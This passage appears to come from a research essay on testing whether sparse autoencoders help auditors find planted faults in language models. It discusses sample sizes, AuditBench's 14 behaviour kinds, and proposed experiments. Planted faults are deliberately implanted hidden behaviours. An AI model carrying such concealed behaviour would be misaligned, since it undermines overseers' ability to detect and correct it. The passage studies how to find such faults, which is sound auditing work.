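If one method finds 70% of the faults and the other finds 50%, the test needs about 90 faults per method. Testing both methods on the same faults reduces that number. If the SAE user alone finds 25% of them and the rival alone finds 5%, about 56 faults are enough. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 kinds of behaviour, and repeating each investigation 16 times does not add new kinds.

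Planted faults may still be easier to find than natural ones, because developers often create them with brief fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear changes in the latents. A useful second stage would be to give the same investigators a newly released model, seal their lists of predicted faults, and compare the lists with the problems users report over the following months. This stage would be slower, and it would be harder to score because some real faults would never be discovered.

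Neither stage would test the use Marks values most, in which developers can name the problem but lack data that isolates it. Shah's objection suggests a way to test it. One team would use an SAE to remove a known cue that no list of words can capture, and another would spend the same number of hours writing examples that separate the cue from the intended behaviour. Both methods would then be tested on the same held-out examples. If writing examples usually worked better, developers would be better off spending their time on data.
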